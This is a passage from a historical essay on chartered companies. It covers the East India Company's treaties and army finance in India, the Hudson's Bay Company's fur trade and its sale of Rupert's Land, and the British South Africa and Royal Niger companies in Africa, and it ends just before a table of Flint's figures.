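In the Carnatic, Muhammad Ali owed the company for the wars that had put him on the throne, and to pay it he borrowed from its employees in Madras at high interest. These creditors wanted him to have more land to tax. In 1773 company troops conquered Tanjore for him, and he pledged its taxes to the creditors.

The directors ordered Madras to give Tanjore back. When the governor, Lord Pigot, obeyed in 1776, a company servant named Paul Benfield claimed about £230,000 from Tanjore's revenues. A majority of the council, several of whom were also creditors, had Pigot arrested, and he died in custody. As in Bengal, the directors had given orders that threatened the private fortunes of the men who were supposed to carry them out.

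In July 1801 a new nawab signed the government of the Carnatic over to the company and received a pension. Commissioners then spent years examining creditors' claims against his family, under an agreement that Parliament confirmed in 1806. They rejected around nine tenths of the claims by value, so many of the loans may never have existed.

Hyderabad did better. In 1798 the nizam dismissed his French-officered regiments and took company battalions instead. Two years later he gave the company land in place of the cash subsidy, but it was land he had recently won from Mysore, the kingdom to his south, as the company's ally, so his older provinces stayed intact. In 1853 a later nizam had to hand over the province of Berar because he was behind with payments for another force under British officers, but his family kept the rest of Hyderabad for as long as the British ruled India.

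The nizam of Hyderabad, unlike Sa'adat Ali of Awadh, had conquered land he could use to pay the company. Hyderabad was also less attractive to the company than Awadh. In 1853 it produced about £19 of revenue per square mile, compared with £48 in Awadh, and Awadh lay next to the company's own territory on the Ganges.

### Why rulers signed

Historians have often argued that these rulers were short-sighted, helping the company to beat their neighbours without seeing that they would be next. Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, tested this idea on the talks before the Third Mysore War of 1790–92. Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, had one of the strongest armies in India. The nizam and the Marathas, who controlled much of western and central India, both joined the company against him.

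Oak and Swamy find that the allies understood the long-term danger, but that the company had become more credible. In 1784 Parliament had restricted its freedom to start wars, which made a treaty with it safer. An earlier version of their argument, *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), points out that military strength could have hurt the company by uniting everyone else against it. Indian rulers did not unite, because they trusted the company's promises more than one another's, and the paper therefore calls commitment "the key to conquest".

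This explains the alliance of 1790 well, but the credibility did not last. Collins notes in *Imperial expansionism* that the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, predicted in 1792 that Tipu would give no trouble "for many years to come". In 1799 the company attacked Mysore again, killed Tipu and installed a ruler of its own choosing. By 1803 it was at war with the Marathas, its allies of 1790. In *The Making of the Indian Princes*, Thompson thinks that this war left the Indian states clearly subordinate to the company.

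Parliament's restriction also can't explain the agreements in Awadh and the Carnatic, because they started before 1784. Judging by Shuja-ud-Daula's sums, rulers seem to have had a simpler reason to sign. A ruler who hired the company could conquer a weaker neighbour or protect himself from a stronger one, and if he refused, the neighbour might hire it instead. Each ruler could be right to sign even though all of them would have been safer if nobody had. Their successors had less choice, because they inherited the treaties along with the company's troops.

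### Roy's explanation of how the company paid for it

Hiring out troops was an old business in India, and the company had competitors. Roy describes eighteenth-century India as a market for protection. The strongest armies, those of the Marathas and Mysore, came from dry, poor country. The richest provinces, such as Bengal and Awadh, belonged to former Mughal governors, who had weaker armies and paid one power to keep another away. In 1761 an Afghan-led coalition beat the Marathas at Panipat, north of Delhi, and the Afghans then went home. When the company obtained Bengal's taxes in 1765 and entered the market, its two main rivals in the north had just weakened.

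It was the only one of these protectors with a rich province of its own. In 1853, Bengal's fertile land yielded £72 of revenue per square mile, compared with £12 in the Punjab. A government that drew the same income from a smaller area needed fewer officials and soldiers to watch over it, so it could spend more of that income on its army.

The company spent that money on regular soldiers. It recruited peasants directly, paid them from the treasury and, by the early nineteenth century, gave pensions or land to men who had served long enough. Its rivals relied increasingly on irregulars, who brought their own horses and expected plunder. Haidar Ali, Tipu's father, once cut the number of days he paid his cavalry for and left them to make up the difference by looting. An irregular who lost his horse got no compensation, so he had good reason to avoid hard fighting. At Panipat, irregulars and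 camp-followers outnumbered the Marathas' regular soldiers by eight to one.

In Roy's view, the rivals' worst problem was how they paid their commanders. A ruler short of cash gave a general the taxes of a district to raise troops. This saved money at first, but it left the ruler with less revenue for the next war, so he had to give away another district. Meanwhile, the generals became strong enough to ignore him. At Panipat, the Maratha commanders attended only to their own troops.

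In Bengal the company instead confirmed the landlords as owners of their estates, but auctioned the land of any who failed to pay the land tax. It made this system general in 1793. Bankers and officials bought many of the estates, and within a few years the armed nobles among the landlords were gone.

Roy's figures for the army and revenue are patchy, but the trend is clear:

| Date | Company troops | Company revenue in India | Revenue of the Peshwa, head of the Marathas |
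|---|---|---|---|
| 1757–1764 | 3,000 (at Plassey) | £3 million | £4 million |
| 1779 | 35,000 | | |
| 1780s or 1790s | 70,000 | | |
| 1800–1808 | 153,000 | £8 million | £4 million |
| 1818–1832 | 130,000 | £13 million | £1.6 million |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the army's growth, because the first covers one battle and the last two cover the whole standing army. The £3 million must also include Bengal's taxes, which the company did not receive until 1765. Still, Welsch also puts the army at over 150,000 men in 1805, more than the British Army had. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century, which probably includes forces that Roy leaves out.

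The allies' subsidies helped pay for the company's army. If the company had 70,000 men in 1797, Awadh was paying for about one in seven of them. But even Awadh's 1798 subsidy was less than a tenth of the company's revenue in 1800, so Bengal's taxes mattered far more.

Taxes did not cover the wars either, so the company borrowed. Its debt rose from 120 per cent of a year's revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809. Lenders in India provided about 90 per cent of the war finance, at roughly double the English rate of interest. The Marathas borrowed from the same bankers, but in the 1760s the Peshwa was already spending about a third of his net income on his debts, while the company's share never rose much above a fifth in the years Roy covers.

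The argument is weakest in the weight it puts on land sales. Roy says that Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million under the last nawabs to over £5 million 25 years later, all of it squeezed from the landlords. The company's accounts show gross taxes of £3.8 million as early as 1766–67. If the two sets of figures are comparable, around half of the increase came in the first two years, while the nawab's old officials were still collecting the money.

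Regular pay did not guarantee obedience. In 1809 more than 90 per cent of the company's European officers in the south mutinied and tried to overthrow the governor of Madras. John Malcolm, one of the company's generals, wrote in 1830 that "this Army is our safety and our danger".

### Weapons, Mughal decline and Indian allies

The National Army Museum credits the company's victories to better European training and weapons. Adyar is strong evidence for this in 1746, and without that advantage nobody would have hired the company's troops. The explanation is less convincing for the wars that decided who ruled India, because by the 1780s Tipu and the Maratha chief Mahadji Sindhia also had European officers, drilled infantry and modern cannon. Foreign officers could also be a liability. When Sindhia's best one left in 1795, neither the ruler nor many fellow officers trusted his successor. The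 company lost battles in the 1770s, before its revenue had grown, and won the decisive ones from the 1790s onwards, which fits Roy's account better than the museum's.

Historians disagree about the older explanation that the Mughal empire collapsed into anarchy and left a vacuum. Welsch rejects it because provinces such as Awadh and Hyderabad became stronger as Delhi weakened. Roy disagrees with Welsch, at least about money. He estimates that the combined revenue of all Indian governments, including the company's share, fell from £38 million in 1707 to £22–29 million in 1800. But his total for 1800 leaves out two high contemporary estimates of Maratha revenue, which he considers badly exaggerated. Including them would raise the total to £36–40 million and leave little or no decline. He may be right to reject them, but the figures can't settle the matter. Either way, the empire's decline explains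 why there were many buyers of protection, but not why the company outlasted the other sellers.

Other historians emphasise the Indians who helped the company. Roy used to doubt that bankers' support explained much, but he has moved towards this view. *The Birth of Modern India*, Open Magazine's review of his later economic history, quotes him as writing that the company came to rule India "because many Indians wanted it to rule India". Merchants moved their money to Calcutta, Bombay and Madras to escape the wars inland, and the bankers of Benares repeatedly declared their support. He adds that the company gained more land by cession than by conquest.

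The evidence about merchants is persuasive. They wanted safe roads and courts that enforced contracts, and the company offered both. But merchants were a small part of the population. Cession also differed little from conquest in a case like Awadh, which counts as a cession although the company's troops already occupied the country and its ruler had tried to abdicate before he signed.

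## The Hudson's Bay Company: powers of government without conquest

The Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from the people around Hudson Bay for 150 years without going to war with them. It had the legal powers of a conqueror from its first day, and no emperor or shogun ruled the country where it traded. Powers of government and a politically divided country were therefore not enough to turn merchants into rulers.

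### A charter for 40 per cent of Canada

Charles II issued the charter on 2 May 1670 to eighteen investors led by his cousin Prince Rupert. The charter, reprinted in Project Gutenberg's *Charter and Supplemental Charter of the Hudson's Bay Company* (2004), granted them all trade in the waters inside Hudson Strait and made them "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the surrounding lands, except any that a Christian ruler already held. Their rent was two elks and two black beavers, due whenever the monarch visited those lands.

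The company could build forts and towns, judge everyone who lived under it, send out warships and soldiers, and make war on any non-Christian people. The East India Company had similar powers by then, but its only comparable grant of land in India was Bombay.

The charter named the territory Rupert's Land. Moore (2026), in *The HBC Charter Comes Home*, puts its area at 40 per cent of what later became Canada. Armitage, in a TLS review, writes that the company at one time controlled a twelfth of the earth's land surface. That seems too high even with the company's later posts on the Pacific, since a twelfth would be more than the whole of Canada.

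The company controlled very little of this. After twenty years it had one factory and at most 70 men on the bay, according to Stephen's *Masters and Servants* (2006). At the same age, the East India Company had more than a dozen trading stations and at least 200 factors. In 1686 French forces captured all three of the Hudson's Bay Company's posts on James Bay, the southern arm of Hudson Bay, and the company was safe from them only after the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713. Even then its traders mostly stayed in their forts on the shore, and OpenTextBC's *Commerce, Collusion, and Conflict in the 18th Century* mentions their reputation for "sleeping by the bay".

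Historians disagree about whether to call the Hudson's Bay Company a company-state. Bradford and Connors (2020), in *The Making of a Company Colony*, accept that it acted like a state in some ways, but think its directors claimed political authority only timidly before the 1810s. In 1815 the directors told the British government that they had rarely used their legal powers except to regulate their own employees and dependants, which suggests that the company's powers as a state were largely nominal.

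### How the furs reached the bay

European hatters made felt from the soft inner hair of beaver skins, and the best skins came from places with hard winters. Indigenous hunters trapped the animals inland. Some wore the skins for a year or more, which rubbed off the coarse outer hairs and made the inner hair easier to felt. Traders then carried the furs to the bay by canoe, often over hundreds of miles. Many of these traders were middlemen who had bought furs from other hunters.

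At the post, Indigenous traders exchanged gifts with the chief factor before they did business. Nobody used money. They priced goods in "made beaver", each worth one prime beaver skin. A blanket officially cost 7 made beaver and a gallon of brandy cost 4, but factors usually charged more and recorded the difference.

The economists Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Agents of Their Own Desires*, used these records to work out what Indigenous traders received at York Factory, the company's largest post. In 1730 the traders brought furs with an official value of 47,656 made beaver and received goods worth 31,834 and gifts worth 1,900. The total they received, 33,734, was 70.8% of the furs' official value, so Carlos and Lewis put the price of furs that year at 70.8 on an index where 100 is the official rate. The company also had to pay for ships, wages and customs duties, so a figure below 100 doesn't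 mean that it was cheating.

The table combines this index with figures from an overview by Carlos and Lewis. The London prices are averages of their yearly figures.

| Years | London price of a beaver skin (shillings) | Price index at York Factory | Beaver skins received there per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1721–29 | 6.8 | About 70 from 1724 | 35,000 |
| 1730–31 | 7.5 | About 70 | 55,600 |
| 1732–39 | 7.9 | About 70, rising from 1738 | 31,000 |
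| 1740–43 | 7.8 | Rising | 34,300 |
| 1750s | 12.6 | Up to 115 | 18,000 |
| 1760s | 13.7 (to 1763) | | 15,500 |

London prices were 5 to 5.5 shillings before 1723 and well above that in most of the next fifteen years, but the company went on paying about the same at York Factory. It raised its price in 1738, when the French trader La Vérendrye opened a post in the country that supplied York Factory. At Fort Albany, further south, the price had jumped from about 70 to 81 in 1732, when La Vérendrye arrived in that area. Rising European demand allowed the company to pay more, but it seems to have done so only when its suppliers could sell to someone else.

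### Fussy customers

Even without French competition, the company had to sell its suppliers things they wanted. In 1740 the suppliers spent 44 per cent of their fur income at York Factory on guns, powder, knives and other equipment, and 9 per cent on household goods such as kettles and blankets. They spent 24 per cent on tobacco and alcohol, and 23 per cent on cloth, beads and other luxuries. The share spent on equipment had been over 60 per cent before 1720 and fell to about 30 per cent by 1770. Alcohol was a fairly small part of the trade in 1740, when the amount sold would have allowed each adult in the region no more than ten two-ounce drinks a year.

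Indigenous traders refused poorly made goods. In 1730 Thomas Macklish, the chief factor at York Factory, warned the directors in London that a cracked hatchet would break in the winter frost and that nobody would take one unless they had to. In 1739 his successor, James Isham, sent home a list of nineteen complaints, including weak gunpowder, short blankets and rings too wide for women's fingers. The directors asked for samples of better French goods. They had already sent teenage apprentices to learn Cree, and by 1702 had printed a Cree dictionary for the company's traders.

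In a later book, *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Carlos and Lewis go further and argue that Indigenous people in the region ate much better than English workers and dressed slightly better, but had worse housing. In a *Book Review* (2012), Stephen doubts that anyone can make this comparison fairly. He also objects that the book treats Indigenous traders as purely economic actors and relies on a chain of estimates, including how much the French bought and how long it took to trap a beaver. These are reasonable objections to the book's conclusions about work and living standards, but they matter less for the prices at York Factory, which come straight from the company's accounts.

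### Why force would not have paid

The region that supplied York Factory covered nearly a million square kilometres. Carlos and Lewis estimate its population at about 8,600, or less than one person per 100 square kilometres. The true figure was probably somewhat higher. Bengal, by contrast, had more than 20 million people, who farmed land that a government could tax.

Seizing the furs would not have brought in much either. Everything York Factory bought in 1730 was worth roughly £21,000 at London prices. The company must have spent less than that on the goods it traded for them, or it would have lost money. So even if it had taken all the furs without paying, and the hunters had somehow kept bringing them, it would have saved less than £21,000 a year at its largest post. Bengal's gross taxes in 1765–66 were more than a hundred times that amount.

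The hunters would not have kept bringing furs to the Hudson's Bay Company if it had conquered them. On Banda, the Dutch East India Company could replace the islanders with enslaved workers because nutmeg trees grow in one place, where an overseer can watch the pickers. Beaver hunters worked in small groups across a huge forest, and they knew how to find the animals and survive the winter there, which the Hudson's Bay Company's employees did not. The hunters also supplied the company's posts with fish and fowl.

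The company could not easily threaten to stop trading, because its Indigenous suppliers didn't depend on it for most of what they needed. According to Carlos and Lewis, at least 75 to 80 per cent of Indigenous labour still went into work outside the fur trade, including hunting, gathering and preparing food.

Fighting between the peoples near Hudson Bay reduced the number of furs that arrived, so the company tried to make peace between them and opened a separate post at Churchill for the northern enemies of the Cree. In India, by contrast, the French and English companies could hire out soldiers to rulers who quarrelled.

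Its employees had little to gain from war either. The company rewarded its chief factors generously each year, according to a University of Oxford case study, and nobody on the bay could have paid them a fortune for changing the government, the way Mir Jafar paid Clive.

Weakness also restrained the company, especially at first. But it did not build a large army even later, when it had posts across the continent. In the nineteenth century most of its employees still worked at outposts that rarely had more than ten men, according to *Fort Churchill, 1821-1900*.

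### Disease and the loss of the beaver

Peaceful trade still did a lot of damage. For much of the eighteenth century, smallpox seems to have been less severe around York Factory than further south, but an epidemic in 1781–82 killed a large part of the population trading at the bay.

The higher prices of the 1730s and 1740s also encouraged people to trap too many beaver. Fort Albany received nearly 23,000 skins a year in 1748 and 1749, but only 3,600 in 1770. To estimate how many animals were left, Carlos and Lewis assume that a population of X beaver grows each year by aX − bX², where a is the fastest possible growth rate and b reflects crowding. Growth is greatest, and hunters can take the most beaver year after year, when the population is half the maximum the land can support. The model suggests that numbers stayed near that level until the 1730s and then fell to about a quarter of the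 maximum.

Hunters had customary rights over territory, but a hungry outsider could kill beaver there for food. This protected people from starvation and also meant that a hunter who spared an animal might lose it to someone else. Stephen objects that skins sold to the company are a poor guide to how many beaver people killed, since rival traders bought some too. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, though the fall at Fort Albany was so steep that it probably reflects some real loss of beaver.

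### The fight with the North West Company

Britain had conquered French Canada by 1763, and merchants in Montreal took over the French fur trade. They formed the North West Company, which sent its men deep into Rupert's Land. The Hudson's Bay Company could do little in court to stop them. Its lawyers advised in 1803 that its trade monopoly was open to dispute, and in the same year Parliament gave Canadian courts the power to try crimes committed in the fur-trade territories.

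The worst violence began when the Earl of Selkirk, a company shareholder, founded a farming colony on the Red River, at present-day Winnipeg, in 1812. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Battle of Seven Oaks*, nobody consulted the Ojibwe, Cree and Métis who already lived there. The Métis were a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. Many hunted buffalo and sold pemmican, a preserved meat, to the North West Company's canoe crews.

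The settlers were short of food, so in January 1814 the colony's governor banned the export of pemmican for a year. The Métis and the North West Company took this as an attack on their business. By the summer of 1815, two thirds of the settlers had left with the North West Company's help. The company's supporters drove out most of the rest and razed the settlement, as eCampusOntario's *Community and Crisis at Red River* recounts.

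Selkirk urged the directors to use their charter and raise a "small military corps". They did not adopt the idea at first, but they appointed some of their own traders as governors and sheriffs and asked the British government for military support. The colonial secretary, Lord Bathurst, left the matter to the authorities in Canada. In Bradford and Connors's view, the company began trying to act as a colonial government during these years.

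In March 1816 the company seized the North West Company's fort at Red River. On 19 June a new governor, Robert Semple, took 28 men to confront about 60 Métis and First Nations men who were carrying pemmican past the colony. Semple, 20 of his party and one of the Métis died in the fight, known as the Battle of Seven Oaks. A government commissioner later concluded that neither side had planned to fight and that Semple's side fired first. That August, Selkirk arrived with 90 discharged soldiers and captured the North West Company's headquarters on Lake Superior.

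Most of this was a fight between two groups of traders, but it was also the closest the company came to a war with the inhabitants of Rupert's Land. Relations had been fairly peaceful while the company only bought furs. Serious trouble started when it brought in settlers who needed land and food, and when it tried to decide what other people could sell.

The two companies merged in 1821 under the Hudson's Bay Company's name and closed half the posts in the region. For over twenty years hunters in much of the north-west had only one buyer. Moore writes that George Simpson, who ran the company's North American operations, imposed prices on them "ruthlessly". By the late 1840s competition was returning from the south, and the Métis were openly ignoring the monopoly. In 1849 a court at Red River did not punish the trader Pierre-Guillaume Sayer for breaking it, and the crowd outside fired guns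 in celebration.

### Selling Rupert's Land

The new Dominion of Canada wanted to expand to the Pacific. On 19 November 1869 the company signed a deed surrendering its rights of government to the Crown so that Canada could take over the territory. Canada paid £300,000, about 18 pence per square kilometre, and the company kept large areas of good farmland.

Nobody had consulted the inhabitants about the transfer to Canada. The Métis at Red River took up arms, which led Canada to create the province of Manitoba in 1870 and negotiate over Métis land titles. British and Canadian law also required the government to make agreements with First Nations before opening their land to settlers. The government signed the first of these treaties in 1871 with the Cree and Anishinaabe of southern Manitoba, and ten more followed over the next fifty years.

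The company had never conquered these people, but Britain and Canada recognised its claim to their land, and it could sell that claim. Phil Fontaine, a former national chief of the Assembly of First Nations, calls the charter's effect "the land swindle". The company had needed these people as skilled hunters, which protected them from war with it. They had much less protection against a government that wanted farms, because settlers could plough the land without their help.

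Canada treated the agreements as surrenders of land and, under the Indian Act of 1876, began moving people onto small reserves. Indigenous leaders have always said they agreed to share the country. The official texts contain the words "cede, yield, release, and surrender", but Moore reports that government negotiators had to promise at every treaty that people could keep hunting and fishing forever.

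## Chartered companies in southern Africa and on the Niger, 1886–1923

By 1874 the English East India Company no longer existed and the Hudson's Bay Company had stopped governing. Between 1881 and 1889, however, Britain chartered four new companies to rule parts of Borneo and Africa. Two of them fought wars of conquest. The Royal Niger Company (the Niger company), chartered in 1886, governed land along the lower Niger, in present-day Nigeria. The British South Africa Company (the South Africa company), chartered in 1889, took over what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia.

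### Empire at private expense

In the 1880s European governments were dividing Africa among themselves. Each needed treaties with local rulers, or its own people in the territory, to make the others accept its claims. Few expected colonies to be profitable. Otto von Bismarck, later the German chancellor, wrote in 1868 that spending on them "very often exceeds the gain", a remark that Connections quotes in its review of Phillips and Sharman's book.

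A company could collect treaties and pay for governing with its investors' money. Sir Percy Anderson, a Foreign Office official, defended the Niger company on these grounds in 1892. In a memorandum quoted in Flint's *Sir George Goldie and the Making of Nigeria* (1960), he credited the company with having "secured to England" the best of the newly opened African rivers. He wrote that ruling the area directly would have meant "a large initial expenditure" and higher costs every year afterwards.

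The dates show how much rival claims mattered. The Niger company's charter, as printed in The Gazette, lists 37 treaties with local rulers, all but one dated between 20 August and early November 1884. In mid-November, the European powers met in Berlin to discuss Africa. In southern Africa, Portugal claimed a large part of the interior by decree on 9 November 1889, eleven days after the South Africa company received its charter. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, sent a protest on 21 November, which is reprinted in The London Gazette's *Mashonaland and Makalakaland*.

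On paper, the government kept much more control than it had over the older companies. The Hudson's Bay Company could make war on any non-Christian people, but the South Africa company's charter, as printed in The Gazette, provided only for a police force. The Secretary of State could settle the company's disputes with chiefs, and the company had to obey him if he objected to how it treated local people or dealt with foreign powers. The company's courts had to respect local law, especially on land, and it could not set up a trade monopoly.

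### The Rudd Concession

Cecil Rhodes had made a fortune from the diamond mines at Kimberley, in the Cape Colony. After prospectors found enormous gold deposits in the Transvaal, a Boer republic, in 1886, Rhodes hoped to find more between the Limpopo and Zambezi rivers. The strongest ruler there was Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, whom the British called the Matabele. Lobengula also claimed authority over many Shona chiefs in Mashonaland, to the north-east. On 30 October 1888 he put his mark to an agreement with Rhodes's partner Charles Rudd and two other men.

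South African History Online's *Rudd Concession King Lobengula Matabeleland 1888* gives the full text of the concession. Lobengula granted the three men "complete and exclusive charge" over all the metals and minerals in his kingdom, and power to do whatever they thought necessary to extract them. They could take lawful steps to keep out anyone else seeking land or minerals, and he promised to make no other grants without their consent. In return he would receive £100 every lunar month, 1,000 modern rifles with 100,000 cartridges, and an armed steamboat on the Zambezi or £500 instead. The agreement did not give them land to farm or the right to govern.

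The regular payment was £1,300 a year. In March 1889 a member of Parliament said the territory was the size of France, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The king probably valued the rifles more than the money, because he feared an attack from the Transvaal.

Lobengula soon said that he had agreed to something much smaller. In a letter to Queen Victoria, reproduced in Think Orange's *Letter from African King Lobengula*, he wrote that Rudd's party had asked him for "a place to dig for gold". When he asked what the document contained, they told him that it held his words and theirs. About three months later, he heard that he had signed away all the minerals in his country. In April 1889 he wrote again, saying that his indunas, or counsellors, would not recognise the paper.

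The evidence on what Lobengula understood is mixed. Charles Helm, the missionary who interpreted, certified that he had fully explained the document to him. Rudd's party also told the indunas during the talks that it wanted rights over the whole country. But Helm later reported that Rudd had made promises that were not in the text, including that no more than ten white men would come to work, that they would not dig near towns, and that they would live under the king's laws. Lobengula may well have understood that the mineral clause covered the whole kingdom and still thought he was admitting only ten miners, who could work little of it.

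Lobengula refused to take the rifles. The first 500 arrived in April 1889, and Cary (1977), in *Jameson and Lobengula 1889-90*, reports that a white man had to guard them at the camp of one of Rudd's colleagues. Rhodes offered one of his agents a £2,000 bonus for getting the king to accept them and confirm the agreement. In October the king compared the original with a copy and admitted that they matched, but he denied having understood that he was giving away all the gold, when he had meant to give the company one hole to dig in.

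By then Rhodes no longer needed the king to agree. In September 1889 he wrote to an agent that "the Home people would now always recognize us", because they knew that "savage potentates" often went back on their word. The British government had heard about the king's denial well before it granted the charter. Hansard records that Henry Labouchere, a Liberal member of Parliament, asked a minister about it on 2 April, and that in August another member wanted to delay the charter until Parliament could debate it. The minister replied that the government was amending the draft.

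The British South Africa Company received its charter on 29 October 1889. Two dukes headed the list of petitioners in The Gazette, but neither took much part in running the company. NZETC's *The Founding of the British South Africa Company*, a pamphlet from the period, includes "encouraging emigration and colonisation" among the company's purposes, although Lobengula had granted no land for colonists.

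### A plan for war in 1889

The company's office in South Africa told its London directors in October 1889 that it would develop the country "quietly and steadily, without bloodshed". Rhodes was meanwhile discussing an invasion with a young adventurer called Frank Johnson. According to Johnson's later account, the plan was for 500 men to travel north in small groups, posing as prospectors, and meet on a river near the Ndebele border. Small Ndebele parties often raided cattle posts there. Johnson would treat one of these raids as the start of a major attack and march on the king in supposed self-defence. A typed agreement between Rhodes, Johnson and a third man is dated 7 December 1889.

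Leander Starr Jameson, a doctor and friend of Rhodes, was negotiating at Lobengula's court at the time and treating the king's gout. Some historians think he hoped for peace and worried about the plans for war. Cary disagrees and quotes a letter of 1 November, in which Jameson approved of Rhodes's view that he would "never be able to work peaceably alongside the natives". Cary argues that Jameson only began writing in favour of peace in January 1890, after his employers did, and the letters support this. At the very least, the company's leaders considered war before they sent any settlers, so the war they later fought can't have been only a response to events on the frontier.

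### The Pioneer Column and the missing gold

In 1890 they went round Lobengula instead of attacking him. Johnson recruited volunteers, the Pioneer Column, by promising each man 3,000 acres and 15 mining claims. Lobengula had agreed to let the party travel to Mashonaland, believing it was civilian, but 500 company police went with it. The column set out on 28 June, kept to the edge of the Ndebele heartland, and on 13 September raised the British flag at Fort Salisbury, now Harare.

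The next day the company reached an agreement with Mutasa, a ruler further east whose territory Portugal also claimed. ARDHI's *Mufambo Basukos Concession 1890* gives part of the agreement, which covered public works as well as minerals. The company paid Mutasa in rifles and other goods worth about £100. When a small Portuguese force arrived in November to take the area back, the company's police drove it off.

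The pioneers found little gold. Stanley (2017), in *Letters by Njube son of Lobengula*, describes the expectation of massive deposits as wrong. The company now had to pay for police, forts and roads in a country that produced almost no income, and its settlers began to hope that the main deposits lay further west, in Ndebele territory.

### The war of 1893

The Ndebele had long raided Shona villages for cattle and tribute, and Lobengula did not think a mining agreement had ended his authority over the Shona. In July 1893 he sent a force to the district around Fort Victoria, a company settlement, to punish Shona he accused of stealing cattle. His men had orders not to harm white people, but they killed Shona who worked for the settlers. Jameson, by then the company's administrator, told the Ndebele to leave. A company patrol followed and shot several as they withdrew.

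The raid gave the company a real grievance, since its workers had died and others had fled the farms and mines. Lobengula tried to avoid a war because he knew what European guns could do, but Jameson began to recruit men for one.

On 14 August Jameson offered each volunteer a farm of about 6,000 acres in the Ndebele kingdom, 20 gold claims and a share of the captured cattle. The company would keep half of the loot, and the officers and men would divide the rest equally. If all the roughly 700 men in the main force took up their farms, they would own more than 6,500 square miles, over three quarters the size of Wales. The offer let Jameson raise an army without paying it from the company's funds. The volunteers would get almost nothing if Lobengula settled the dispute, so from August onwards both the company and its soldiers had a strong interest in fighting.

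The main columns had five Maxim guns, an early type of machine gun, and other quick-firing weapons. About 5,000 Ndebele attacked them at the Shangani river on the night of 25 October. The usual estimates are that 1,500 Ndebele and four people on the company's side died. The Ndebele attacked again at Bembezi on 1 November and may have lost another 2,500 men. These figures are rough, but they show how badly the attackers fared against the machine guns. The columns occupied Bulawayo, Lobengula's capital, on 4 November, and the king died a few months later as a fugitive. About a thousand Tswana soldiers under Khama, a ruler to the south-west and an old enemy of the Ndebele, had fought on the company's side.

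The charter allowed the Secretary of State to take the dispute with Lobengula out of the company's hands, but he did not stop the war.

### The Jameson Raid and the risings

Rhodes was also prime minister of the Cape Colony by this time, and he wanted to bring the Transvaal under British control. Thousands of foreigners worked in its gold mines but could not vote, and he and Jameson helped plan a rising among them. Jameson was to ride in from the border with the company's police to support it.

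He needed a base for this. The company asked for a strip of the Bechuanaland Protectorate, which bordered the Transvaal, but Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, at first refused. He explained in a dispatch in The Gazette that he had objected to armed men there who were not "under the exclusive control" of the Crown. The government then agreed with Khama and two other Tswana rulers that the company would administer the protectorate outside their reserves. The company was to become the border authority, so Chamberlain's objection no longer applied.

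Jameson crossed the border on 29 December 1895 with about 500 men. The rising in Johannesburg had not happened, and the Boers forced him to surrender four days later. Only Rhodes, his partner Alfred Beit and Albert Grey among the company's directors had known of the plan. Rhodes and Beit had to leave the board in 1896 but returned in 1898.

The raid took away most of the company's police, and in March 1896 the Ndebele rose. Since 1893 the company had seized much of their cattle, given land to its volunteers, and demanded taxes and labour. Drought, locusts and rinderpest, a cattle plague, made things worse, and a religious leader, the Mlimo, blamed the settlers for them. Several hundred of the roughly 4,000 settlers died in the risings, and Britain had to send troops. Rhodes negotiated a peace with the Ndebele later that year.

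The company claimed to have freed the Shona from Ndebele raids in 1893. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Shona revolt against the company, which began in June 1896 and lasted until October 1897.

The company lost much of the government's trust because of the raid, but it continued to govern its territory, which it had named Rhodesia. It governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923 and Northern Rhodesia until 1924. By then Southern Rhodesia's white settlers had voted for self-government instead of joining South Africa. EBSCO's *British South Africa Company* therefore seems to overstate the raid's effect when it attributes the company's downfall in Rhodesia to it.

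### Thirty-five years without a dividend

The South Africa company paid no dividend between 1889 and 1924. It spent more on government than it earned from business, and between 1908 and 1912 it had to raise its share capital from £6 million to £12 million. Over those 35 years without a dividend, £100 invested at 2.5 per cent a year, about the yield on British government bonds in the 1890s, would have grown to £237.

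*When should we expect a reasonable return on our investment Mr Rhodes?*, a study of the British South Africa Company's shareholders, quotes one who complained on behalf of the "commercial men" among them. He said the directors had done admirably if the aim had been to create a prosperous colony, but he and others had expected "a very handsome return for our money after waiting a certain time".

Some people could still make money without a dividend by selling their shares in 1895, when London investors were excited about South African mines and the price rose steeply. Rhodes's group and its London partners could also profit from the Rudd Concession, which they had kept in a separate company. The South Africa company at first owed that company half the net profits of any mining, an arrangement that most of the public probably knew little about. Ordinary shareholders therefore paid the whole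 cost of government but were entitled to only half the mining profits.

The company became very profitable after it stopped governing, mostly from royalties on copper in Northern Rhodesia, where it kept its mineral rights until 1964. The copper boom began only in the late 1920s, and the company had acquired most of its claims in the north through treaties, so the war of 1893 contributed little to this income.

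Rönnbäck and Broberg (2022), in *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, study how the British South Africa Company handled the end of its charter, and treat chartered companies as institutions with political aims of their own. African Economic History Network's *Regulatory capture in the British Empire* goes further and argues that the company captured the imperial government that was meant to regulate it. The company's success in keeping its copper royalties fits this argument, but it did not always get its way. In 1918 it lost its claim to own Southern Rhodesia's unallocated land.

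### How the Niger company got its monopoly

The Niger company grew out of an existing trade in palm oil, which was used to make soap and candles. So many British merchants competed to buy the oil along the lower Niger that they made little profit. George Goldie, a former army engineer, merged the main British firms in 1879. He then fought a two-year price war that forced his French competitors to sell out by October 1884.

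In an interview with Reuters in July 1899, Goldie said he had followed a plan since 1877 and played it out "like a game of chess" (reprinted in Riaz, 2019). If that was true, his company was very different from the English company in Bengal, whose directors had opposed conquest. But he was speaking as the government was arranging to buy him out, when it suited him to look far-sighted.

His charter allowed the company to govern wherever local rulers had ceded it that power, as The Gazette shows. By 1896 its chairman was claiming more than 400 treaties, and members of Parliament were still asking to see them, according to Hansard. Flint examined several of the treaties from the Forcados river, in the western delta, and concluded that company men had forged them. The chiefs had supposedly signed with crosses because they could not write, but the crosses were neat and identical.

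The charter forbade any monopoly of trade but let the company charge customs duties to pay for its government, and Goldie used these duties to create a monopoly. A rival merchant had to buy a licence, call at the company's port and pay duty on both imports and exports. He could buy land on the river only through company officials. The Niger company paid the same duties on its own goods, but it paid them to itself and spent the money on its own police and administration.

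Merchants from Liverpool tried to break in anyway, even though they traded at a loss. The table uses figures from Flint.

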